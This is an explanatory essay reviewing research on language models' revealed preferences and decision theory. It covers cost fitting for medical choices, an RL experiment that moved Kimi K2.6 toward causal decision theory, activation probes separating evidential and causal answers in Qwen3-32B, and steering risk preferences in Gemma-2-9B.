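Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express when asked general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues say their own method mainly measures stated preferences, since they ask the model directly which outcome it prefers. Other researchers study what a model does, for example by inferring the values of gpt-oss-20b from its moves in a grid.

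Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred models' preferences from their medical decisions under uncertainty. They described patients to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The possible conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, and its answer did not affect any real patient's care.

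The same decision can reflect different preferences if the beliefs behind it differ. A model that rules out heart disease might think the disease very unlikely, or it might not mind missing a case. So in a separate prompt the researchers asked each model for the probability p that the patient had the condition. They then assumed three costs: c_FP for a false positive, c_FN for a false negative and c_defer for deferring. The expected costs of the acts are

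- Diagnose the condition: (1 − p) × c_FP
- Rule it out: p × c_FN
- Defer: c_defer

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and deferring 0.5, and let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Ruling the condition out has the lowest expected loss when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it does when p is above 50%, and deferring does in between. An experimenter who saw a model switch at those two points could infer the ratios between the losses.

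Real decisions are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model with three options, in which an act becomes less probable as its expected cost rises. They chose the costs that made the observed decisions most probable and reported only their ratios, because the data can't separate the absolute size of the costs from the amount of noise in the decisions. Random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%.

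The researchers also asked each model to state the costs, once for the condition in general and once for the particular patient. They then calculated how often the model's actual decision was the cheapest one under each set of costs:

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
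| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences describe the models' later behaviour much better than stated preferences do. The difference was large for three of the models, but for Llama-4 Scout the fitted costs were less than a point better than the costs it stated for each patient.

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers appear to have scored them on the same decisions they used to fit them. Three parameters can't overfit hundreds of decisions by much, but they can capture a simple pattern, such as deferring almost every time, which the models did in some conditions. A very low cost of deferring would reproduce that pattern even if the models weren't weighing risks. This could help explain the most extreme result, for diabetes, where GPT-5 with minimal effort matched its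 fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its stated costs in none.

The wording of the request for stated costs also matters, because the prompt was about what the relative costs *should* be when designing or making a diagnosis. A doctor might sincerely believe that missing a disease is ten times worse than a false alarm and still practise less cautiously. Similarly, the gap between a model's stated and fitted costs could reflect a difference between its view of good practice and how it actually chooses, rather than a failure to describe what drives its choices.

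A better test of the fitted costs is whether they predict the effect of a change in the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers told the models which costs to use and predicted how much this would reduce the total cost of the models' decisions, assuming the models adopted the new costs and kept the same beliefs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91, but those predictions used information about the decisions they were meant to predict.

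In another experiment, they gave the models the correct probability for each patient and predicted the improvement, assuming the costs would stay the same. This time the correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with smaller actual ones. Supplying the probability had changed the models' beliefs, but it had also made the models less willing to defer, which changed their apparent costs.

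The fitted costs changed substantially even when the researchers copied into the decision prompt a probability that the model itself had given in a separate conversation. This would have added no information for an agent that already held that belief and weighed it against stable costs, so its decisions should have stayed the same. Either the models did not use those probabilities when deciding, or their costs depended on how the question was presented.

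### Summarising choices and computing a utility

A utility function can describe an agent's choices even if the agent did not make them by comparing utilities. Take a program that always picks the option with more letters. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and a utility function equal to the number of letters predicts every choice, but the program does not consider what the options mean. A language model might likewise choose by how pleasant the words sound or how often people praise such outcomes in its training text. Yamin and colleagues accept that their method describes only a model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

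Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations. The probes worked better in deeper layers and in larger models, where they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted to the choices. Because the model was given only one outcome at a time, the probes could not have been detecting the answer to a comparison, so the activations carry information about how an outcome will fare in later choices.

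That is some evidence for an internal scale of value, but a probe for general pleasantness would also do well on many of these outcomes. For example, it would easily rank a fall in global poverty above an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses this information when it chooses, though they suggested methods for doing so in future work. One such method is to steer along the probe's direction, as researchers have done for risk preference in Gemma-2-9B.

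They did change the weights of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on 10,196 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model simulated the citizens using profiles drawn from US census data, with six citizens voting on each question. On 2,550 other questions, the fine-tuned model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This shows that training can change the model's choices, but the model was trained on exactly this kind of choice, and the test questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes. The open-ended questions are more informative. On these, the model named the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. The new utilities therefore predicted free-form answers almost as well as the old ones had, but neither set predicted most of them.

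Zhou and Ackerman tested whether these utilities motivate a model to do better work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models then compared the work written for a high-ranked outcome with the work written for a low-ranked one, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. If the utilities motivated the models, the work for high-ranked outcomes should have been better.

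The models did not write reliably better when the work was for an outcome they preferred. That work won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were able to write better, since a direct instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28.

Work for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause, so promised outcomes did affect the models' work in that case. This weakens the objection that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. However, the researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from safety training rather than the models' own rankings. Fitted preferences do sometimes predict behaviour outside the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026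 experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

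## Kimi K2.6 trained against copies of itself

Most of the studies so far recorded the answers of models as their developers had released them. It is hard to tell from these answers why a model leans towards one theory, because models differ in size, training text and much else. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself and compared it with the version before this training. Their research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reports that Kimi learned to defect and then endorsed CDT more often when asked about decision theory in general.

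### The training games

The team wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game between Kimi and another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. In one, two vendors sell the same goods at a one-day fair, and each must either keep the standard price or cut it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and a haiku that mentions a river counts as cooperation. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up.

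The standard payoffs to Kimi are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | +2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates gives up one point so that the copy gets two. In 16 of the 32 prompts, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2.

The team trained Kimi with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-graded attempts more likely. At each step the team sampled 16 attempts, called trajectories, for each prompt, each including a chain of thought and a final choice. A trajectory's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the choices of the other 15. The team trained a rank-32 LoRA until Kimi's behaviour settled, which took 70 steps, or about 36,000 trajectories.

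### Why the grades favour defection

Suppose that a share p of the trajectories in a large group cooperate. With the standard payoffs, the average grades are

- Cooperators: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- Defectors: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Whole group: p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

If three quarters of the group cooperate, cooperators get a grade of 0.5, defectors get 1.5 and the group averages 0.75. The algorithm, a variant of the common method GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each grade, then makes trajectories with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Here cooperators end up at −0.25 and defectors at +0.75. If a fraction p of the group cooperates, cooperators end up at p − 1 and defectors at p, so cooperation scores below average unless the whole group cooperates.

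In a group of 16, the numbers shift slightly because no trajectory plays against itself. With 12 cooperators and 4 defectors, each cooperator earns 0.47 and each defector earns 1.6, but the average is still 0.75.

The group's average equals p, so it falls from 1 when every copy cooperates to 0 when every copy defects. Training therefore makes Kimi earn fewer points. If training can adjust only the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p / (1 − p)), a small rise in the log-odds raises the group's average at a rate of p(1 − p). The cooperators' grade minus the defectors' grade is −1, and the expected training update is that difference times p(1 − p). The update therefore equals the gradient of the group's average with the sign reversed.

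The algorithm improves Kimi's score against a fixed opponent, although one reader of the research note argued that it must be badly broken because it lowers its own average reward. The algorithm compares the two choices while holding the other copies' choices constant, even though the resulting weight update changes every copy. CDT makes the same comparison when it treats the twin's choice as something the agent cannot affect.

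A theoretical result agrees with this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action and come to choose the action with the highest value. It proves that, with enough exploration, such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent has that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the agent's policy must be a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The theorem does not cover GRPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions without learning their values. The paper leaves such methods to future work, but the calculation above covers GRPO in Kimi's games.

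Other models have drifted towards defection under similar training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to play three games against themselves, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. When each player was rewarded for its own points, all the models ended up playing greedily. In a bargaining game, greedy agents earned 27.5 points a round against each other, while agents rewarded for the two players' combined points earned 49.9. In Kimi's standard game, a combined reward would favour cooperation instead, because a cooperator would score 1 + p and a defector p. So the pressure towards defection comes from rewarding each copy separately, and a developer training a team of agents might well reward them for their combined results.

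### From choices to stated views

Kimi's chains of thought changed along with its choices. At the first step, it wavered at length over the market-stall game, then held its price, reasoning that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion. At step 70, it again noted that the other vendor was an identical instance, but it concluded that both would slash their prices because slashing pays more whatever the other vendor does. It followed the standard causal argument, dismissing the idea that its choice could influence the other's because the two choose simultaneously.

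To find out whether the change extended beyond the games, the team asked Kimi to name its favourite decision theory. Across 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸). If the team drew 1,000 samples from each version and used an ordinary test for comparing two proportions, that p-value implies a rise from roughly 10% to roughly 34%, so CDT would still be a minority view. Most of Kimi's other answers favoured FDT or updateless decision theory over plain EDT.

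The team also gave both versions the 130 attitude questions from DTBench. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. If each of the 26 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a shift towards CDT at least this large would occur about five times in a million. The net change of 22 is about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, which implies a fall from about 69 to about 47. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so confusion about the theories is unlikely to explain the shift.

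The questions that changed show how far the training carried over:

| Subject of the question | EDT to CDT | CDT to EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
| A prisoner's dilemma against copies | 3 | 0 |
| A stag hunt | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract | 3 | 2 |

A stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, but leaves you worse off than not cooperating if they don't. The seven changed answers about predictors are the benchmark's best evidence of transfer, because none of the training games mentioned a predictor. But Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma, so Kimi may have applied the same argument to a new story. The net change on abstract questions was one answer, so the evidence that Kimi changed its view of the theories themselves comes mostly from the question about its favourite theory.

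Even that view depends on how the question is worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples both before and after training. LessWrong mostly recommends cooperating, so a model with a settled view that cooperation is irrational should have answered yes to both questions. Instead, Kimi reasoned its way to agreeing with LessWrong in its chain of thought.

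In another question, the team told Kimi that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, and asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of samples before training and 25.4% after. In an earlier trial run, the trained model had justified choosing CDT by calling the forum's users amateurs. The team checked whether training had made Kimi hostile to LessWrong in general and found little sign of it. Before training, Kimi was already rude about the forum in just over half of the samples in which it chose CDT.

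### A cause without a mechanism

Unlike the released models compared on DTBench, the two versions of Kimi differ only in their training. Both answered the same questions, so a fixed bias in the wording, or a fixed habit of guessing what the questioner wants to hear, could not by itself make their answers differ. The experiment is good evidence that training on these games changed Kimi's answers.

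It is less clear which part of the training caused this. The algorithm reinforced whole trajectories, so it made Kimi more likely to write arguments for defection as well as to defect. Kimi wrote thousands of causal arguments during training and may simply have become more likely to repeat them. If so, learning to defect changed Kimi's views on decision theory less than the result suggests. Four of the prompts may have encouraged causal arguments, since they stated that Kimi's choice had no direct effect on the other player's, and three of those used the word "causal". Kimi might also have moved towards textbook game theory in general, including CDT.

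Control runs could distinguish between these explanations. One would train Kimi to defect without a chain of thought, so that the algorithm reinforces only the choice. Another would train it on games against unrelated opponents, where EDT and CDT agree, to see whether CDT gains as much support. The team compared the trained model only with the original.

Training a model on choices alone may be enough to change how it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky decisions called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. But describing one's habits is different from judging which decision theory is correct, since a model could accurately report that it defects and still regard defection as a mistake.

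Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the risk-taking effect in Gemma-2-9B with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, in a single layer. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and extracted the main direction of the difference. Adding that direction to the original model as a steering vector made it describe itself as risk-seeking in every test response, as the LoRA had.

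Running the same procedure on Kimi would be informative, and the team has published the trained weights. If a single direction made the original Kimi both defect against its copies and name CDT as its favourite theory, the two changes would probably share a mechanism. If one direction affected only the choices and another only the stated theory, training probably taught Kimi two separate things. So far, the experiment shows that changing the weights changed the answers, but it doesn't show which activations changed or whether Kimi represents the theories at all.

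### Whether defection implies CDT

The twin prisoner's dilemma separates the theories cleanly only when the twin is certain to make the same choice. Kimi's copies have the same probability of cooperating, but because sampling is random, one may cooperate while another defects. Suppose Kimi assigns probability m to a copy matching its choice, whichever choice it makes. Under EDT, cooperating in the standard game has an expected value of 2m − 1 and defecting has an expected value of 2(1 − m), so an agent following EDT should cooperate only if m is above 75%. In the prompts that give a lone defector 10 points, the threshold is about 92%. An agent following EDT would therefore also defect if it had moderate doubts that its copies would match its choice.

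One reader of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, who generally prefers FDT, thought that FDT probably recommends defecting in this set-up. One reason is that the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, so the scores in every group add up to zero and universal cooperation earns exactly as much as universal defection. An agent that cared about this relative score would do better to defect if there were any chance that some copies would choose independently.

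However, the prompts did not tell Kimi about the relative scores. They described points, and an FDT agent that wanted points would always cooperate in the standard game. In the other sixteen prompts it would not. When a lone defector gets 10 points, the average for a group that cooperates with probability p is

p² + 9p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p²

Each copy's expected score is highest at p = 9/16, where it is about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if all copies cooperate. So in half of the training prompts, the best shared policy is to defect about 44% of the time.

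EDT and FDT both allow some defections in these games, so Kimi's choices alone cannot show that it adopted CDT. The arguments in its chain of thought and its later answers are better evidence. At step 70 Kimi reasoned from the stated payoffs and never mentioned the grading. The reader who raised the objection still found the shift towards CDT unsurprising, since CDT offers the simplest argument for defecting and people commonly associate CDT with defection. Another reader suggested explaining the grading in the prompt. If Kimi then defected because of the relative scores, and its support for CDT did not grow, that would favour the FDT interpretation.

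### Realism and effect size

The team designed the experiment to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and says the result shows only that the effect can occur. It thinks developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. Training on ordinary multi-agent tasks might have a similar but weaker and noisier effect, though models could receive far more of it. Later training might also easily override a preference for CDT. The team has no good estimate of the effect's size under realistic conditions.

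Among released models, the more capable ones favour CDT less, which suggests that the effect has been small so far. A member of the DTBench team takes this as a sign that AI companies do not yet do much of the relevant training. The trend is equally consistent with companies rewarding their agents as a team, or with other training outweighing the effect.

The researchers propose a contest in which one group builds realistic training that instils CDT and another tries to prevent it. The defenders could train the model to work out which policy it would want all its copies to follow, and to follow that policy itself. In the standard game the model would then always cooperate, leaving no defections to reinforce. The attackers could respond by raising the lone defector's payoff to 4 points, which makes cooperating 75% of the time the best shared policy. A model that cannot randomise reliably would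 struggle to keep to that rate, and the algorithm would reinforce each defection until the model always defected. In the original experiment, the best shared policy for the prompts that offer 10 points already requires randomising, so the defenders' strategy would need a source of randomness there too, such as a random-number tool.

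## A probe for evidential and causal answers in Qwen3-32B

Training changed Kimi's answers about decision theory, but nobody has yet looked at what changed inside the model. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project that put constitutions into models' prompts, tested whether the activations of a different model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B, differ between evidential and causal answers to the same problem. A linear probe separated the two kinds of answer without error on the validation set from layer 40 of the 64 onwards. However, this result is weak evidence about Qwen3's own decision theory, because Qwen3 read the answers but never chose one.

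The study has not been peer reviewed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generated the data pipeline, interactive plots and commentary. *Activation Space Viewer*, the project's main page of plots, recommends caution about the code and commentary but describes the activations and probe results as real model outputs. The plots and commentary cover only the probing, but the project's repository also contains write-ups of its steering and LoRA experiments on Qwen3-32B.

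### Pairs of supplied answers

The data set has 350 prompts, each with two pre-written answers, one EDT-style and one CDT-style. According to *Layer Evolution Viewer*, another of the project's pages, the prompts cover only 70 scenarios, an average of five prompts per scenario.

Qwen3 processed every prompt twice, once with each answer in the place where its own reply would go. This is called a forced completion, and the model generates no text itself. The project ran Qwen3 in non-thinking mode, which skips the chain of thought, and used a compressed version that stores each weight in about 4 bits. For the last token of each answer, the project recorded the residual stream, a vector of 5,120 numbers, at nine layers between 0 and 63 and again after the model's final normalisation.

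Let eᵢ be the activation for prompt i with the EDT answer and cᵢ the activation with the CDT answer. The project's first measure is the difference between the two averages:

δ = mean(EDT) − mean(CDT) = (1/N) Σ (eᵢ − cᵢ)

The right-hand side shows why pairs help. Whatever a prompt adds equally to both activations cancels out, so δ does not depend on which topics the prompts cover. But anything that regularly differs between the two answers remains in δ, including the recommended act, the vocabulary and the final token. *Activation Projection Explainer*, the project's guide to the mathematics, claims that the pairs differ only in their decision-theoretic stance and that this controls for answer length. Pairing alone can't guarantee that, since it would depend on how closely the two texts in each pair match.

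The second measure is a logistic probe, trained to tell EDT answers from CDT answers. Its direction w can differ from δ, because training can give less weight to directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons, and δ isn't adjusted for that variation. *Layer Evolution Viewer* treats w and δ as the same direction, but *Activation Projection Explainer* attributes the accuracy figures to the logistic probe. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that δ separates the answers equally well, which matters because δ is the natural choice for a steering vector.

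### Why principal component analysis can miss the difference

*Activation Space Viewer* can plot the activations in two ways. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most, without using the labels. In that plot, EDT and CDT answers may overlap almost completely even at layers where the probe separates them perfectly.

To see why, take two classes of equal size whose averages are a distance g apart along some direction, and suppose that each class has a standard deviation of s along it. The total variance in that direction is

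s² + g²/4

PCA picks out directions where this total is large, whereas a probe needs a direction where g is large compared with s. Suppose that along one direction s is 10 and the two classes have the same average, so the variance is 100. Along another direction, the averages are 2 apart and s is 0.1, so the variance is 1.01. The second direction separates the classes by 20 standard deviations, but PCA ranks it far below the first. If one more direction varied as much as the first, a plot of the top two components would leave out the direction that separates the classes.

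The other plot has δ on the horizontal axis and the largest remaining source of variation on the vertical axis. The project calculates δ from the same points it plots, so some left–right separation would appear even if the labels meant nothing. But *Activation Projection Explainer* takes a clean separation as a sign that the model's representations genuinely differ.

The effect can be large. Take 700 vectors of pure noise, each with 5,120 independent coordinates of standard deviation s, and divide them at random into two groups of 350. By chance alone, the distance between the groups' averages would be about

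s × √(2 × 5,120 / 350) ≈ 5.4s

The noise would form two clusters more than five standard deviations apart when plotted along the line between the averages. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes this false separation smaller, but it is still a reason to distrust the plot. The logistic probe has a similar problem. With more coordinates than examples, it can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only its accuracy on answers it wasn't trained on is evidence of a real difference.

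### How the difference grows through the network

The length of δ rises from 0.4 at layer 0 to about 145 at layer 63, then falls to 9.1 after the final normalisation. *Activation Projection Explainer* interprets the rise as the model building an increasingly robust distinction between EDT and CDT. It also suggests that the last layers may simply be preparing different next-token predictions.

The length of δ alone is a poor measure of how distinct the two classes are. Doubling every activation at a layer would double δ without making the classes any easier to tell apart. Activations in Qwen3-32B get longer in later layers. In the workshop paper *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) measured their average length as 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. Dividing the length of δ by the spread within each class would allow a fairer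 comparison between layers.

The final drop also comes mostly from rescaling. The normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division gives every vector a length of √5,120, or about 72, but keeps its direction, so the probe's accuracy stays high.

### The last token

The probe already does well above chance at layer 0, where the activation is just the embedding, the vector the model looks up for a single token. This vector contains nothing about the prompt or the rest of the answer, so at this layer the probe can only have learned which tokens tend to come last in EDT answers and which in CDT answers. If many EDT answers ended in "box" and many CDT answers in "boxes", for example, it could sort them without any information about the reasoning.

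*Activation Projection Explainer* recognises this artefact and points to two signs of it. First, validation and test accuracy differ a lot at layer 0, which suggests that the probe has fitted coincidences in the data. Second, δ is tiny there (0.4), but this is weaker evidence, since that could be a sizeable difference if the embeddings are short.

The same problem could affect later layers, because information about the last token can persist in the residual stream. Attention also brings in information from the rest of the answer, including the act it recommends and words such as "correlated" or "causes". A probe at layer 40 might score 100% by detecting those words, even if Qwen3 had no general representation of either theory. The rise in accuracy after layer 0 shows that later activations carry more than the identity of the last token, but the extra information need not be about decision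 theory.

Mráz and Shenk's results give some idea of how much wording can contribute. They trained probes on forced completions that favoured either the short or the long term, also in non-thinking mode. Their training questions used overt time markers, such as "the next 30 days" and "10 years". They then tested the probes on 100 new questions of the same kind and on 300 questions that implied a time horizon without stating one:

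| Probe | Overt time words | No overt time words |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Logistic regression | 99.0% | 83.5% |

These are the best scores across the layers they tested. The logistic probe made errors on 1% of the answers with time words and 16.5% of those without. The second result is still much better than chance, but it doesn't establish that the probe detected time horizon. Mráz and Shenk point out that the long-term answers without time words tended to be more abstract and preventive, and the short-term ones more local and reactive. They interpret their probes' accuracy only as evidence that a linear readout can recover the contrast in the training texts.

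The decision-theory probe needs a similar test. An experimenter could first end every answer with the same neutral sentence. At layer 0, the two activations in each pair would then be identical and accuracy would fall to exactly 50%, so any accuracy above that at later layers would have to come from the rest of the text. The experimenter could then train a classifier on word counts alone. If that also scored close to 100%, the probe's perfect score would not be evidence that it detects anything more abstract than vocabulary.

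The small number of scenarios also makes the perfect score less impressive. If different versions of a scenario were in both the training and the validation set, the probe could have scored well because the validation answers closely resembled its training data. Mráz and Shenk avoided this by keeping both answers to a question in the same set. Even with whole scenarios held out, there would be few independent tests. Suppose the validation set contained 14 of the 70 scenarios, and the versions of each were so alike that the probe classified either all of them correctly or none. A probe that failed on 19% of scenarios would still get all 14 right about one time in twenty.

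### Recognising an answer and choosing one

Forced completions are useful because they give the experimenter equal numbers of EDT and CDT answers to every problem, even if the model would nearly always choose the same answer. They also keep the experimenter from mistaking differences between problems for differences between theories.

The drawback is that the activations reflect what the model has just read. If one model always takes one box and another always takes two, but both can tell an evidential argument from a causal one, the same kind of probe could score 100% on each. For this reason, probes might work equally well on the original and retrained versions of Kimi, although one endorses CDT much more often than the other. The probe's success is therefore more like a correct answer to a capability question than an answer to an attitude question. Even a model that could not work out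 what either theory recommends might represent the difference in style between the two kinds of argument.

To study the model's own choice, a researcher would have to read the activations before the answer appears. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports an experiment on other tasks in which linear probes, trained at the last token before the chain of thought, predicted the model's final answer. On most tasks the probes had an AUC above 0.9. (The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Steering along the probes' directions also flipped more than half of the answers.

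Newcomb-like questions would make such a probe harder to train, because models choose the EDT answer so often that there would be few CDT answers to learn from. The experimenter could vary the predictor's accuracy and the sums of money until the model gave both answers reasonably often, but would then have to check that the probe was predicting the choice rather than just detecting the numbers in the prompt. Repeating a single prompt would keep the numbers fixed, which would help if the model sometimes gave different answers to it. However, the activations before the answer would be the same each time, so the probe could predict only how likely each answer was.

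### Control problems and the EDT label

The project's scenarios fall into three groups. The first contains versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor and boxes. The second contains related problems with different stories, including the smoking lesion and an employer's evaluation. The third contains controls on which EDT and CDT agree, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The controls check that the probe does not respond when the theories agree.

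This check is harder to interpret than it seems. A completion can argue evidentially or causally for the same act, so a probe that detects the style of reasoning *should* still separate the answers to the control problems. A probe that fails to separate them may be detecting only the recommended act, such as taking one box, while one that succeeds may be detecting either the reasoning or just its vocabulary. The controls can help distinguish a probe for acts from a probe for arguments, but passing the project's check would not show that a probe detects a decision theory.

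The labels also don't include FDT. FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a probe trained on one-boxing answers could be detecting what the two theories have in common. The smoking lesion could help to separate them, because FDT gives the same answer as CDT there. *Activation Space Viewer* groups the smoking lesion with problems that have "the same logical structure" as Newcomb's, which is reasonable for comparing EDT with CDT but not for distinguishing EDT from FDT.

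Qwen3-32B's own views might not fit either label. Most models in the early-2026 survey *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If Qwen3-32B did the same, it would be giving the EDT answer to the first problem and the CDT answer to the second.

A third set of completions, written from the standpoint of FDT, would show how the probe classifies FDT answers. In the smoking lesion problem, FDT recommends the same act as CDT but for a different reason. If the probe grouped the FDT answers with the CDT answers there and with the EDT answers in Newcomb's problem, it would probably be tracking the recommended act. If it grouped them with the EDT answers in both problems, it would more likely be responding to how the answers argue.

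### From reading to steering

*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a post by the project's author about the wider project, treats an intervention as the decisive test. It proposes finding a direction for evidential reasoning and checking whether steering along it changes a model's preference for cosmic norms. The post's main claims concern Gemini, which shifted most when given the constitution, but Gemini's weights are not public. An experiment on Qwen3 could show that the mechanism exists in that model, but not that it explains Gemini's behaviour.

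LoRA allows a second kind of intervention, weight-space steering. In a common form, an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights as the steering vector.

Mráz and Shenk show that a direction taken from forced completions can affect what Qwen3-32B freely chooses. They steered along their short-term-to-long-term direction, scaled to length one, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated. They asked the model to choose between a sum of money now and an equal or larger sum later. The delay ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was up to 100 times the immediate one.

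They summarised the choices as an indifference multiplier, the ratio at which the model would value the two sums equally. If A is the share of the tested range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now, the multiplier is

m = 100^A

An impatient model has a high A and so needs a large reward for waiting. Steering at layer 40 had these effects:

| Steering strength | Average multiplier | Chose the later sum |
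|---|---|---|
| −128 (short term) | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 (long term) | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The direction came from texts about plans and priorities, so its effect on financial choices is good evidence that it does more than reproduce the format of the training questions. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the direction, had smaller effects that did not consistently match the sign of the steering. However, a strength of 128 is large, at 36% to 63% of the activations' usual length in the layers tested. Mráz and Shenk also accept that the direction may combine time horizon with related properties such as abstraction.

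A comparable test for decision theory would add multiples of δ while Qwen3 answered Newcomb's problem for itself. With $500,000 in the visible box, EDT switches to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 75%, which leaves room to observe a shift in either direction. Strong steering towards CDT should make the model take both boxes at any accuracy. The experimenter could test the same steering on the twin prisoner's dilemma to check that the vector doesn't only make the word "one" more likely, and could also ask capability questions under steering. If steering towards EDT made Qwen3 say that *CDT* recommends one box, the vector would be promoting a familiar answer or confusing the model, and a change in its attitude answers would not show that it had come to favour EDT.

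A successful result in non-thinking mode might not hold when the model reasons before answering. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, tested steering on 470 items covering 11 kinds of cognitive bias, such as neglect of base rates. A probe direction that controlled an ordinary instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights in both modes, so a direction might carry over more easily, but a long chain of thought would give the model many chances to return to its original choice.

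## Measuring and steering risk preference in Gemma-2-9B

The Qwen3-32B probe learned from answers that somebody else had written, but a steering vector can also come from the model's own choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built one for attitudes to risk in Google's open-weight Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They measured which gambles the model preferred, found a direction in its activations that tracked those preferences, and steered along it.

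An agent that values each extra dollar less than the last will turn down some gambles that pay more on average, whether it follows CDT or EDT. The study therefore doesn't test either theory, but its method would also suit Newcomb-like questions.

### A chain of choices

Every gamble in the study paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The researchers gave Gemma two gambles, A and B, and it chose one. They kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a new random one, shuffled the order and asked again, 3,000 times in all. Each prompt contained only the current pair, with no record of Gemma's earlier choices.

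This sequence is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain spends longest at the gambles that Gemma tends to keep. To turn that into a measurement, Zhu and colleagues assume that when Gemma holds gamble z and meets a new gamble z′, it switches with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

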